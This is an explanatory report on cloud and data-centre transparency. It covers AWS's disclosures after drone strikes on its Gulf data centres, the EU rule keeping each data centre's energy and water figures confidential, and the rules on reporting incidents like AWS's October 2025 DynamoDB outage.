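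AWS had some excuse for the delay. Its staff may not have been able to enter the building, and blaming a foreign military too early could have been a serious mistake. Goel (2026), in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, cites a Bloomberg report from that Sunday that the link with the war was still unclear. But customers needed to know the cause to judge the risk, because a drone strike on one zone, unlike a power fault, is a reason to worry about the others. In its 21:41 notice, AWS advised customers who needed a quick recovery to restart in an unaffected zone or another region. A pharmacy chain that restarted in mec1-az3, then an unaffected zone, would have been offline again about twelve hours later. AWS described that new failure as a localized power issue too, although it already knew that something had struck the first building.

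The notices may also have been inexact about the damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. In that account, a direct hit on one Dubai site disabled 14 server racks and affected five more, while another site took an indirect hit and had a smaller fire. AWS had told the public that drones struck both sites directly. The difference would hardly have changed what a customer should do. The small number of racks suggests that the loss of power and cooling, along with water damage, caused much of the harm.

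AWS's advice to leave improved quickly. By the night of 2 March it was suggesting that customers of its Bahrain region copy their data elsewhere, and it repeated this more firmly the next day, a month before the region failed. In September it wrote that most customers had moved in time, which is to its credit. But CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that AWS has not said how much data was lost or how many customers lost it, so nobody outside the company can tell how many customers had not moved in time.

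After 3 March AWS in effect switched to affected-party notice, sending messages to each customer's private dashboard. That is a reasonable way to reach people who have machines to move, but everybody else had to learn about the April strike from the combatants and local authorities. The Guard claimed the attack, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. The public log has no entry between 3 March and 30 April. In July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central Bahrain site with cruise missiles, and Euronews got no response from Amazon for its report *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's September notice on Bahrain mentions the damage in March and April and nothing later.

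People who used the affected services had even less information. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told its customers that a regional IT disruption had taken its app offline, but did not mention AWS.

### Whether fuller disclosure would have changed customers' choices

The exact distance between zones would probably not have mattered to anyone planning for war. Whether zones are ten or ninety kilometres apart makes a large difference in a flood or fire, but a drone that can cross the Gulf can reach them at either distance. AWS had already published that every zone lies within 100 km of the others. It presented this as a strength of the design, but a customer who took the risk of war seriously could have concluded from it that three zones were no protection.

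The hidden dependencies are a better argument for disclosure. Customers could not have worked out from AWS's public description that losing two zones would stop new machines from starting in the third, or that it would disrupt the console they use to manage their systems. A customer who knew this would have had good reason to keep machines ready in another region instead of planning to start them after a failure. Large customers may have learned some of this under a non-disclosure agreement, but a small pharmacy chain is unlikely to have a sales representative who offers one.

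Some customers would have stayed in a single region whatever they knew about redundancy, because a second region costs money every month and some countries restrict sending certain data abroad. Kevin Miller, chief technology officer of the software company IFS North America, told TechTarget that moving data out of a damaged region raises legal compliance questions as well as safety ones, and admitted that "sometimes we don't know where our data is". Cloud companies now discuss a "digital embassy", in which data moves to another country but keeps the legal protection of its home country. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that this is possible today, but that banks and some other customers would need regulators to approve it.

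Customers reacted to warnings. Careem moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back, according to Centrum.cz. Most Bahrain customers left after AWS urged them to, if AWS's account is right. This suggests that a prompt and frank notice of the cause would have helped more in March than a better description of the design, at least for customers with the staff to act on it. For the others, only a copy made before the war would have helped, and they had to decide whether to make one with only the published description to go on.

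### Whether it would have helped Iran

Iran found the buildings even though AWS keeps their addresses secret. Chapple told AP that data centres are massive and hard to hide. They are also vulnerable to air attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that destroying some of the cooling units can take a site offline without damaging the server halls.

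Publishing a map of which buildings belong to which zone could help an attacker. To shut down a region with few drones, an attacker needs to hit buildings in two different zones, not two in the same zone. Iran did this in the Emirates within a day, but it is not public whether it knew the layout or was lucky. The answer matters for judging how much the secrecy protects data centres. If Iran was lucky, publishing the map would have made the next attack easier.

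The map matters less, though, because the Guard said it was punishing particular companies, and an attack on any building they own would serve that purpose. In late March it published a list of 18 potential targets, including American technology companies and the Emirati AI company G42, as EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported.

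Operators in the Gulf have since become more secretive. Watters said that Oracle had added data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia but was reluctant to say where they all were, in case "bad actors" worked it out. Secrecy may protect a small site in a rented building for a while, but it can do little for a campus of several gigawatts. EnterpriseAM, citing Reuters, reports that the Emirates is considering spreading its largest planned AI campus over many sites across the country.

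Most of what the pharmacy chain needed to know would not reveal where any data centre is. AWS could publish, for each service, what stops working when one zone fails and what stops when two do. It gave customers part of this information for S3 on the afternoon of 2 March, when two zones were already down. An attacker would learn from such a list that hitting two zones does far more harm than hitting one, but anyone can guess that from the design AWS already advertises.

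## The European Union rule that keeps each data centre's energy and water figures confidential

Public authorities in the European Union hold detailed figures on the energy and water use of individual data centres, but a March 2024 regulation stops them from passing those figures on. The public gets only totals and averages for a whole country or for the EU. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, proposed the secrecy clause, and a journalists' organisation has since challenged it under an international treaty.

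### What operators must report

The standing duty comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), which the EU adopted in September 2023. Article 12 covers data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for a few hundred AI chips. Member states must, through their own laws, make the operators publish certain facts about each site. The directive exempts anything that trade-secret law protects, as well as sites that serve only defence and civil protection.

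An annex lists the facts that operators must publish. IDED's *EU Energy Efficiency Directive* quotes the list from an earlier version, which covers the site's name, owner, operator and municipality, its floor area and installed power, its data traffic, and its performance over the last year, including energy consumption, water usage and renewable energy. When negotiators agreed the text, Computer Weekly's *SDIA applauds EU-led push to make datacentres reuse waste heat* took this requirement at face value and reported that the directive would force operators to disclose more environmental data publicly.

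The European Commission, the EU's executive, then wrote the detailed rules. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators had to send their first figures to a European database by 15 September 2024. They now report by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. The main figures for each site are:

- installed power of the computing equipment, and floor area;
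- total energy consumption, with separate figures for the computing equipment and the back-up generators;
- total water use, and how much of it is drinking water;
- waste heat that somebody outside the site reuses, and its temperature;
- renewable energy, divided into on-site generation, long-term purchase contracts and certificates;
- capacity of the servers and storage;
- level of redundancy in the power supply and cooling.

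The database uses these figures to calculate efficiency ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy consumption divided by that of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and power conversion used no energy. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the site's water use in cubic metres per megawatt-hour of energy consumed by its computing equipment.

For each country and the EU as a whole, the Commission publishes the number of sites that reported, their total installed power, their total energy and water consumption, and averages of the ratios. It breaks an average down by size or type of data centre only if at least three sites fall into the category, presumably so that nobody can work out a single site's figures.

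### How the clause entered the regulation

The European Commission circulated a first draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), on 11 December 2023. Under Article 5, the figures would be "made public in an aggregated manner, at Member State and Union level", with no mention of confidentiality. The preamble twice described the figures in the database as "made public by the reporting data centres". On that description, operators would publish each site's figures and the Commission would add them up.

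At the start of 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope sent comments proposing the same new article, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* for the journalism cooperative Investigate Europe. The proposed article classed all information on individual data centres as confidential, citing commercial interests, so that nobody could get it through a freedom of information request either.

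The Commission adopted the final regulation on 14 March 2024. Article 5 kept the sentence about aggregated publication and gained a paragraph requiring the Commission and the member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". The paragraph adds that such information "shall be considered confidential information affecting the commercial interests" of owners and operators, and refers to the provisions in EU law that let authorities refuse requests on commercial grounds. According to Schmidt and Joyner, the Commission had taken the companies' article almost word for word.

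The Commission removed the two phrases about figures "made public by the reporting data centres" but kept a similar one. The final preamble still states that an operator "should make public and communicate" the figures for every site. The new paragraph binds only the Commission and the member states, so it does not excuse an operator from publishing its own figures. If every operator did so, much of what the authorities keep confidential would already be public.

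Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, called the copying "shocking". Officials often borrow wording from consultation responses, and a suggestion is not bad merely because Microsoft made it. The larger problem is that the change determined whether residents and researchers could ever ask for the figures, and the draft had given them no reason to expect it.

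### The Commission's reasons and the commercial case

In the preamble, the Commission concluded that it had to keep the reported figures confidential because the directive bars operators from publishing information protected by laws on trade secrets and confidentiality, and provides for the European database to be public "on an aggregated level". Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), a law firm's commentary, also found that both the directive and the regulation recognise that the information may be sensitive.

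The wording about the database is the Commission's best argument. Parliament and the national governments chose a public database of totals, and a single request for every site's figures would undo that choice. But the same lawmakers told operators to publish figures for each site, so they can hardly have considered those figures secret in general. The trade-secret exception also protects only actual trade secrets, while the Commission's clause covers everything in the reports, including the type of refrigerant in the cooling system.

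The Commission told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. This is partly right. Under the December draft, the database would not have published figures for individual sites, but the authorities would have judged each request for them under the ordinary rules. An EU official, speaking anonymously, added that the Commission had received many comments on the topic, analysed them and "adopted a text reflecting it, as per usual practice".

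People close to the matter gave Schmidt and Joyner a more practical reason, that operators might stop reporting if the Commission published each site's figures. The Commission depends on operators' own measurements, and it needs a reasonably full database to set efficiency standards later. But the law already requires operators to report, so this reason amounts to an admission that the Commission does not expect member states to enforce that requirement.

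Microsoft and DigitalEurope did not respond to Investigate Europe. But the commercial argument they had made to the Commission is serious, at least for electricity. A yearly electricity figure for the computing equipment alone would let outsiders estimate a site's chips much more accurately, and from two years' figures a competitor could see how quickly the operator was expanding. If a landlord has a single large tenant, the landlord's report would in effect describe the tenant's business. The usual security objection to publishing spare capacity also applies to redundancy levels.

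None of this justifies keeping water use secret, because a competitor would learn much less from water figures. Microsoft has since given up non-disclosure agreements with local governments, but the clause it proposed still prevents a national authority from telling residents how much water a nearby data centre uses.

### Refused requests and missing reports

In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to stress that they were "obliged to keep confidential" the figures for individual sites, according to Schmidt and Joyner. Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch-based non-profit that investigates governments and companies across borders, then tested how the authorities would respond. It requested the full set of figures in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission, according to its report *Data Centre Silence* (2026).

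Authorities refused many of the requests, some saying that the information was confidential and others that they did not have it, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. The second reason is surprising, because the regulation gives each member state access to every report from its own territory. Those authorities might mean that they had never downloaded the reports, which operators send directly to the European database in countries without a national reporting system.

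Operators have their own duty to publish these figures, but many have not done so. Of the 186 Dutch data centres above the threshold in late 2025, 44 published their electricity use and 47 their water use, about a quarter in each case. Lighthouse Reports considers the Netherlands one of the more open countries.

Many operators do not report their figures even to the authorities. Schmidt and Joyner, citing EU data, write that 36% of eligible data centres had reported, or around 770 sites, which implies that about 2,100 should have. The Commission considered only 80% of the submitted data accurate and reliable. IO+'s *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (2026) gives 770 as the number of sites that the rules cover, but that seems to be the number that had reported.

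The electricity totals support a figure of roughly this size. The sites that reported used 20.7 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, a Greek account of a Politico story. The International Energy Agency estimates that all EU data centres used around 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The database therefore covers about 30% of the industry's electricity use, though the agency's estimate also includes sites too small to report.

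This makes even the published totals hard to use. Reported electricity use rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025 and reported water use by 52%, but the public cannot tell how much of the rise came from new data centres and how much from operators who had not reported before. Figures for individual sites would let the public separate the two. The low share of operators reporting also weakens the Commission's practical argument, since nearly two-thirds failed to report despite a guarantee of secrecy, though even fewer might have reported without one.

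### The complaint under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention is a treaty that gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. The EU is a party, so the convention takes precedence over EU regulations. On 28 September 2026 Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the convention's compliance committee. The complaint's text was not yet public that week, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*.

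*Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the allegation that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret. Lighthouse Reports argues in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the Commission is breaching all three of the convention's rights, because people cannot participate properly in decisions about data centres without knowing what existing ones consume.

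Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause may violate the EU's obligations. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, said it was "clearly in violation". Jerzy Jendrośka, who sat on the compliance committee for 19 years, could not recall a comparable case. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, accepts that some of the data may deserve protection but thinks authorities should decide case by case.

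The treaty allows authorities to withhold commercial information that the law protects, but it requires them to read that exception narrowly, consider the public interest in disclosure, and release information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. Much therefore depends on whether a data centre's figures count as information on emissions, and whether a regulation can declare a whole class of information confidential in advance.

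The Commission has a reasonable defence on emissions. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that even a direct link to emissions is not enough to bring information under the emissions rule. The carbon dioxide from generating a data centre's electricity is emitted at a power station elsewhere, and taking in water is not an emission. Burning diesel in the site's own generators is a much clearer case of an emission. Lighthouse Reports could also argue that the site emits heat, which EU law on industrial pollution treats as an emission. It is hard to predict whether the committee would accept that.

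The complaint looks stronger on the blanket rule. Water and energy use are environmental information even if they are not emissions, so an authority should still weigh the public interest before refusing to release them. The Commission could reply that EU courts have accepted general presumptions of secrecy for some kinds of file, such as those from state-aid investigations. It could also argue that the clause refers to access laws that themselves allow disclosure when the public interest is strong enough. On this reading, an authority would still have to consider a request for one site's water use on its merits. But the Commission told authorities by email that they were obliged to keep the figures confidential, so it will be awkward for it to rely on this reading now.

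The committee was due to decide in November whether to admit the complaint. The Commission did not answer Politico's request for comment on it. The committee cannot annul a regulation or impose a fine, and its findings can take years to have an effect. For example, it took until 2017 to find, on a complaint from 2008, that the EU gave environmental groups too little access to its courts, and the EU did not change its law until 2021. Pressure from members of the European Parliament may work faster. In May 2026 some of them called on the Commission to scrap the "unlawful" secrecy, according to a headline listed in Investigate Europe's *Blackout* (2026).

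### What the proposed rating labels would publish

A week before the filing, on 21 September 2026, the European Commission adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It would give every reporting site a public label with grades from A to G, like those on refrigerators. Parliament and the national governments had two months to object but could not amend the text. The database would issue the first labels by 15 August 2027, and the Commission would review the scheme by the end of 2028.

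Under an earlier draft from March, published with the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), the label gives the site's name, type, operator, location, size category and opening date, grades for PUE and WUE, the shares of renewable energy by source, and a measure of how hot the local climate is. It also shows whether the site helps to balance the electricity grid and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. The September version adds nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026).

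The label would not give a site's total energy or water use. To make the labels possible, the European Commission's March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), rewrote the confidentiality clause to exempt only the information on the label, "in the form in which it appears on the label". The public would therefore see the grade but not the ratio behind it. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) confirms that the September text keeps everything else confidential. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) confirms that the September text leaves out each site's total electricity use.

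An efficiency grade is a poor measure of the burden a data centre places on a town, because a very large, efficient data centre can use more energy and water than a small, wasteful one when both run at full load all year.

| | Small site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Load of the computing equipment | 1 megawatt | 100 megawatts |
| PUE and grade | 2.0 (G) | 1.15 (A) |
| Electricity in a year | 17.5 gigawatt-hours | 1,007 gigawatt-hours |
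| WUE and grade | 1.5 (G) | 0.1 (A) |
| Water in a year | 13,140 cubic metres | 87,600 cubic metres |

The site with two A grades uses nearly seven times as much water and more than fifty times as much electricity as the one with two Gs. The size category would help a little, but the largest category in the existing rules covers everything over 10 megawatts, so it groups a 12-megawatt site with one of several hundred. Ratios are useful for other purposes, such as helping a business compare how well two landlords run their buildings. The Commission could also use the grades to set minimum standards. Its consultation on those standards closes on 14 December 2026.

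The labels would also be less precise about location than the directive. Operators currently report the municipality, but the March draft replaces this with a statistical region, which typically has between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants. But a public list of named sites would be new, and it might reveal some data centres that outside trackers have missed. It probably would not show which cloud providers rent space in them, because the landlord reports for a shared building.

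Industry objects to the scheme for different reasons. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that the scheme neglects differences in engineering and location. The complaint has some merit, since a site in a hot place needs more cooling, and an operator can often save electricity by evaporating more water, which improves its energy grade but worsens its water grade. The Commission's answer is to print the climate measure on the label and attach a document explaining such trade-offs. Lighthouse Reports calls this dispute a "phoney war" because the scheme already contains most of the exceptions that the industry wanted.

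IO+ also warns that a site running on coal or gas at night could still report a high share of renewable energy by buying enough certificates over the year. The March draft tried to prevent this by requiring certificates from the same 15-minute periods in which the site used the power, but only in countries where such certificates are available.

### The draft agreement on faster construction

The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. On 26 November 2026, Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* reported on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up the expansion. This is probably the three-way deal described in Adnkronos' *Ue*. In June, data-centre operators, grid companies, energy suppliers and public authorities declared that they would try to reach that deal by the end of the year. Companies could promise in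 such an agreement to publish figures for individual sites, but this would not oblige the authorities to release the figures they already hold.

*Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that more than 100 groups planned protests in 15 countries for early November and called for a moratorium on new projects. Residents may also get less time to object to particular sites, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to limit public consultation on the environmental effects of major projects to 90 days (Schmidt and Joyner). An operator's records from its existing data centres would be some of the best evidence of what a new one will consume, but under the 2024 clause residents cannot get them from the authorities.

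## Amazon's October 2025 outage and the rules on reporting cloud incidents

AWS's best-known failure of 2025 began just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October (Monday morning in Europe), when a fault in its own software cut off its main database service, DynamoDB, in the Northern Virginia region. AWS says the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 the next afternoon. Within days it published a detailed account of the cause, though no law required it to. Where laws do require reports after a cloud failure, the reports mostly go to regulators.

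### The cause and the chain of failures

A program connects to DynamoDB by name, and DNS, the internet's address book, gives it the numeric addresses of machines that can respond. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the fault was in the software that keeps these DNS entries up to date. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should respond for each name, and a second, the Enactor, applies it. AWS runs three independent Enactors in three availability zones so that updates continue if a zone fails, but on the night of the outage two of them interfered with each other.

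1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, began work, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name in the region and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its check, made only once at the start, was by then out of date.
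4. The second Enactor finished and deleted plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put in place.
5. The name now had no addresses, and the inconsistent records kept every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to correct them by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. Spreading systems over several zones did not protect customers, since programs in every zone looked up the same regional name. The spare Enactors were part of the cause, because the failure required one Enactor to overtake another.

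Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the entries at 2:25 AM, but the outage went on for almost twelve more hours. EC2, the service that rents out machines, keeps a "lease" on each physical server and depends on DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases expired during the failure, and when DynamoDB came back, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 AM they began limiting new work and restarting some of the lease managers.

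New machines began starting again at about 5:30 AM, but a backlog left many without a working network connection. The system that checks AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, started using some of these machines before they were fully connected. Its checks then failed intermittently, so it repeatedly removed healthy load balancers and put them back. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM.

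Machines that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept a copy of their DynamoDB tables in another region could use it, though changes reached it late. But some problems spread well beyond Virginia. Customers elsewhere had trouble signing in to AWS's console. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used one common type of login could not run queries on Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because Redshift relied on a system in Virginia to check that login. Customers also could not open or read support cases for nearly three hours. The support site had moved to another region as designed, but a faulty response from an account system then locked out legitimate users.

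AWS did not name the customers or AI services that went down. They included the AI search company Perplexity, whose chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly blamed AWS. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also stopped answering many users. An AI company that answered questions on machines it already had running in the region might have noticed little, while one that started new machines as demand rose, or kept its users' accounts in DynamoDB, would have had serious problems.

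### What AWS, Microsoft and Google publish after an outage

AWS had published its summary by 23 October, three days after the outage ended. Readers of the forum Hacker News were discussing it that day in a thread titled *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in US-East-1 Region* (2025). AWS (2021) also took three days to report an earlier failure in the same region, publishing on 10 December about an event on 7 December.

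On its post-event summaries page, AWS commits to publishing a summary after any issue with "broad and significant customer impact", such as the failure of a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. It promises to describe the issue's scope, contributing factors and remedies, and to keep each summary online for at least five years. But AWS puts no number on "significant", so it decides which outages qualify, and it sets no deadline for publishing a summary after an issue is closed.

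Microsoft and Google have similar habits. Microsoft aims to publish a preliminary review of a major Azure outage within about three days and a final one within about two weeks. Google usually posts a short account first and a full one later. All three companies had a large outage in 2025, which makes their reports easy to compare:

- Google's, on 12 June, came from a policy update with blank fields that crashed a system used to check customers' requests. Google disclosed that the faulty code had gone in on 29 May, without the safeguards that would have let engineers switch it on gradually. It also admitted that its status page had gone down in the outage, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.
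- Microsoft's, on 29 October, came from a faulty configuration change to Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic. Microsoft's reviews list the repairs it plans with an estimated completion date for each.
- AWS explained the mechanism of its failure at least as fully as the others. It did not disclose when the defect entered its software, why the first Enactor was so slow, or when it would finish most of the repairs.

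Reports like these rarely include the number of customers affected, the cost to them, or earlier near misses with the same cause. AWS wrote of "increased" error rates without giving the rates. A lawyer preparing for claims would advise leaving out these figures, although AWS might also reply that it cannot know what an outage cost a customer. Information about near misses matters more to other operators, because a defect that had nearly caused a failure before would suggest a weakness in how the company checks its software.

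The voluntary reports are still valuable. AWS had a strong commercial reason to describe its bug well, since the engineers who read such reports advise their employers on which cloud to use. InfoQ (2025), a site for software developers, reported that AWS's summary started discussions about redundancy, running systems in several regions and leaving the public cloud.

### Which rules would require a report

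The table shows how each rule would apply if the same software fault happened again in December 2026. It assumes that every EU country has put the NIS2 directive into national law.

| Rule | Would the outage need a report? | To whom and by when | Who else would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Almost certainly, from AWS | National authority: warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after the notice | Customers "where appropriate"; the public if the authority so decides |
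| DORA (EU) | Yes, from badly affected financial firms | Their regulator: 4 hours after classing the incident as major and at most 24 after learning of it, with two later reports | Clients whose financial interests suffer |
| UK critical third parties regime | Yes, from AWS, if it seriously disrupts services on which the financial system depends | Financial regulators and affected firms, "as soon as is practicable" | Nobody |
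| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, if enacted | Probably, from AWS | Regulator: notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Affected customers |
| CIRCIA (US), not yet in force | Probably not, as there was no attacker | Federal cyber agency, in 72 hours | The public, as anonymous statistics |
| SEC rule (US) | Probably not, as the cost to Amazon was small | A public filing, 4 business days after the company finds the incident material | Everyone |

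### The European Union: NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 is a 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of important services, and it covers cloud and data-centre providers. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which includes events caused by bugs as well as break-ins. Operators must indicate in their first warning whether they suspect a malicious act. They add an initial assessment of severity and impact in a fuller notice, and give the likely root cause and the remedies in a final report.

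Only a "significant" incident triggers these deadlines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns that word into figures for each type of provider. A cloud incident is significant if any of these is true:

- the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes;
- for more than an hour, its availability is limited for over 5% of its users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever is smaller;
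- somebody is suspected of maliciously compromising the data, or the data of over 5% or a million of those users is compromised for any reason.

The law firm A&O Shearman says the Commission raised the thresholds for several types of provider after consulting on a draft. Data-centre operators face lower thresholds and must report an incident if a data centre becomes completely unavailable for any length of time, if its service is limited for more than an hour, or if somebody compromises physical access to the building. Any provider must also report an incident that causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, providers must also report two incidents within six months that have the same root cause if together they reach the financial threshold.

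The 30-minute test is hard to apply to AWS's outage. DynamoDB was unavailable for nearly three hours to programs trying to make new connections in Virginia, but it worked in Europe. An operator could argue that the "service" is DynamoDB worldwide, so it was never completely unavailable. A regulator seems to have a better case under the one-hour test, because the sign-in errors outside Virginia lasted about 94 minutes and the Redshift fault about as long. It is not public whether these problems affected 5% of European users. AWS probably met the financial test anyway. Its revenue was about $33 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or €500,000 roughly every two minutes, and it would have owed service credits to many customers.

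AWS would have reported to the authority in Luxembourg, where it has its European headquarters. If the deadlines ran from DynamoDB's failure at 08:48 Luxembourg time on 20 October, the warning was due by 08:48 the next day and the fuller notice by the same time on 23 October. The final report, in which the directive required AWS to explain the cause, would have been due about a month later. AWS had published its root-cause analysis weeks before then.

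It is less clear that the duty was binding at the time. A directive generally takes effect through national law, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 countries, including Luxembourg, that they had not fully adopted NIS2. It is also not public whether AWS filed a report. After consulting the operator, an authority can inform the public, or order the operator to do so, if this would help deal with the incident or otherwise serve the public interest. AWS had already told the public most of what it would have disclosed under such an order.

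The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance, makes the cloud provider's customers responsible for reporting incidents. A bank must report a "major" technology incident whether the fault lies in its own systems or a supplier's. Suppose a German bank's payment app depended on the Virginia region, was down for three hours, and left customers in Germany and Austria unable to pay. The bank would probably have to report, since an outage of over two hours in a critical service that also affects two EU countries meets the usual criteria. Its first report would be due the same day. The bank would know little about the cause beyond what AWS told it, so DORA requires contracts for critical services to make the provider tell the bank about developments that might affect the service.

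In November 2025, EU regulators named 19 technology companies as critical to the bloc's financial industry, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Three EU-level regulators can now supervise those companies directly, so they can inspect AWS and ask it for information, but banks still file the formal incident reports. A regulator that receives hundreds of reports about one outage can at least see how far it spread, which AWS did not disclose.

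### The United Kingdom: financial services first

The UK has gone further by requiring the provider to report to financial regulators. PRA (2024) sets out the rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. The provider must report an event that causes "serious disruption" to a service whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, or that seriously harms the firms' data or other assets. Disruption includes a service not performing as intended, even without an attack. The rules apply wherever the provider carries out the service, so they cover a fault in Virginia.

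The Bank of England's parallel rules require three kinds of report. The first covers the nature of the disruption, when the provider detected it, the services and countries affected, the expected recovery time and, "if known", the cause. The provider must then send an update after any significant change. After the repair, a final report gives the root causes, the remedies with a timeline, and the provider's estimate of how likely the incident is to recur. The provider sends all three to the regulators and the affected firms, and also gives the regulators the names of those firms.

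This would have given British banks several things missing from AWS's public summary, such as a timeline for the repairs. But the rules set no deadline in hours. "As soon as is practicable" could mean twenty minutes or the next day, so a provider worried about liability has some room to wait. The information must be accurate and complete, and a provider that later finds an error must tell the regulators immediately. In the Gulf, AWS took nearly 36 hours to mention drones on its public dashboard. If a British bank had depended on that region for a critical service, a rule like this would have made it harder for AWS to defend being so vague.

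AWS did not have to report its October 2025 outage under the UK's rules for critical third parties, because they bind a provider only after the Treasury designates it. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), a law firm's commentary, cites the outage as showing how much British finance depends on a few suppliers. The Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle effective 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). It has since added five more suppliers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. From 18 March 2027, financial firms must also report incidents, generally within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets the threshold, according to the law firm TLT.

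Designated providers also have a continuing duty to map the connections between the systems behind each critical service, and the first four must do so by July 2027. Such a map should have revealed that Redshift checked logins through Virginia. The rules list test results and a redacted yearly self-assessment among the documents that banks must receive, but not the map. A bank could argue that it needs the map too, since it is entitled to enough information to manage its risks.

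A hospital or shop using the same AWS service gets none of this. It relies on the general cybersecurity regulations of 2018, which give a cloud provider 72 hours to notify the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator, of an incident with a substantial impact. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten these rules. Early in 2026, the security consultant Ed Felix wrote in *Building a resilient nation* that the bill would require a first notice within 24 hours, a full report within 72 hours, and notice to customers of significant incidents, with fines of up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover. He also expected closer scrutiny of boards. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the bill would extend the regulations to data centres of one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts or more if a company uses the site only for itself.

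The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as proposed legislation. The bill's most useful part for an outage like this one is the notice to customers, which would reach businesses outside finance that have no account manager to ask. Providers will need to send it through a channel that keeps working during an outage, which AWS's support site did not.

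### The United States: rules about attacks and investors

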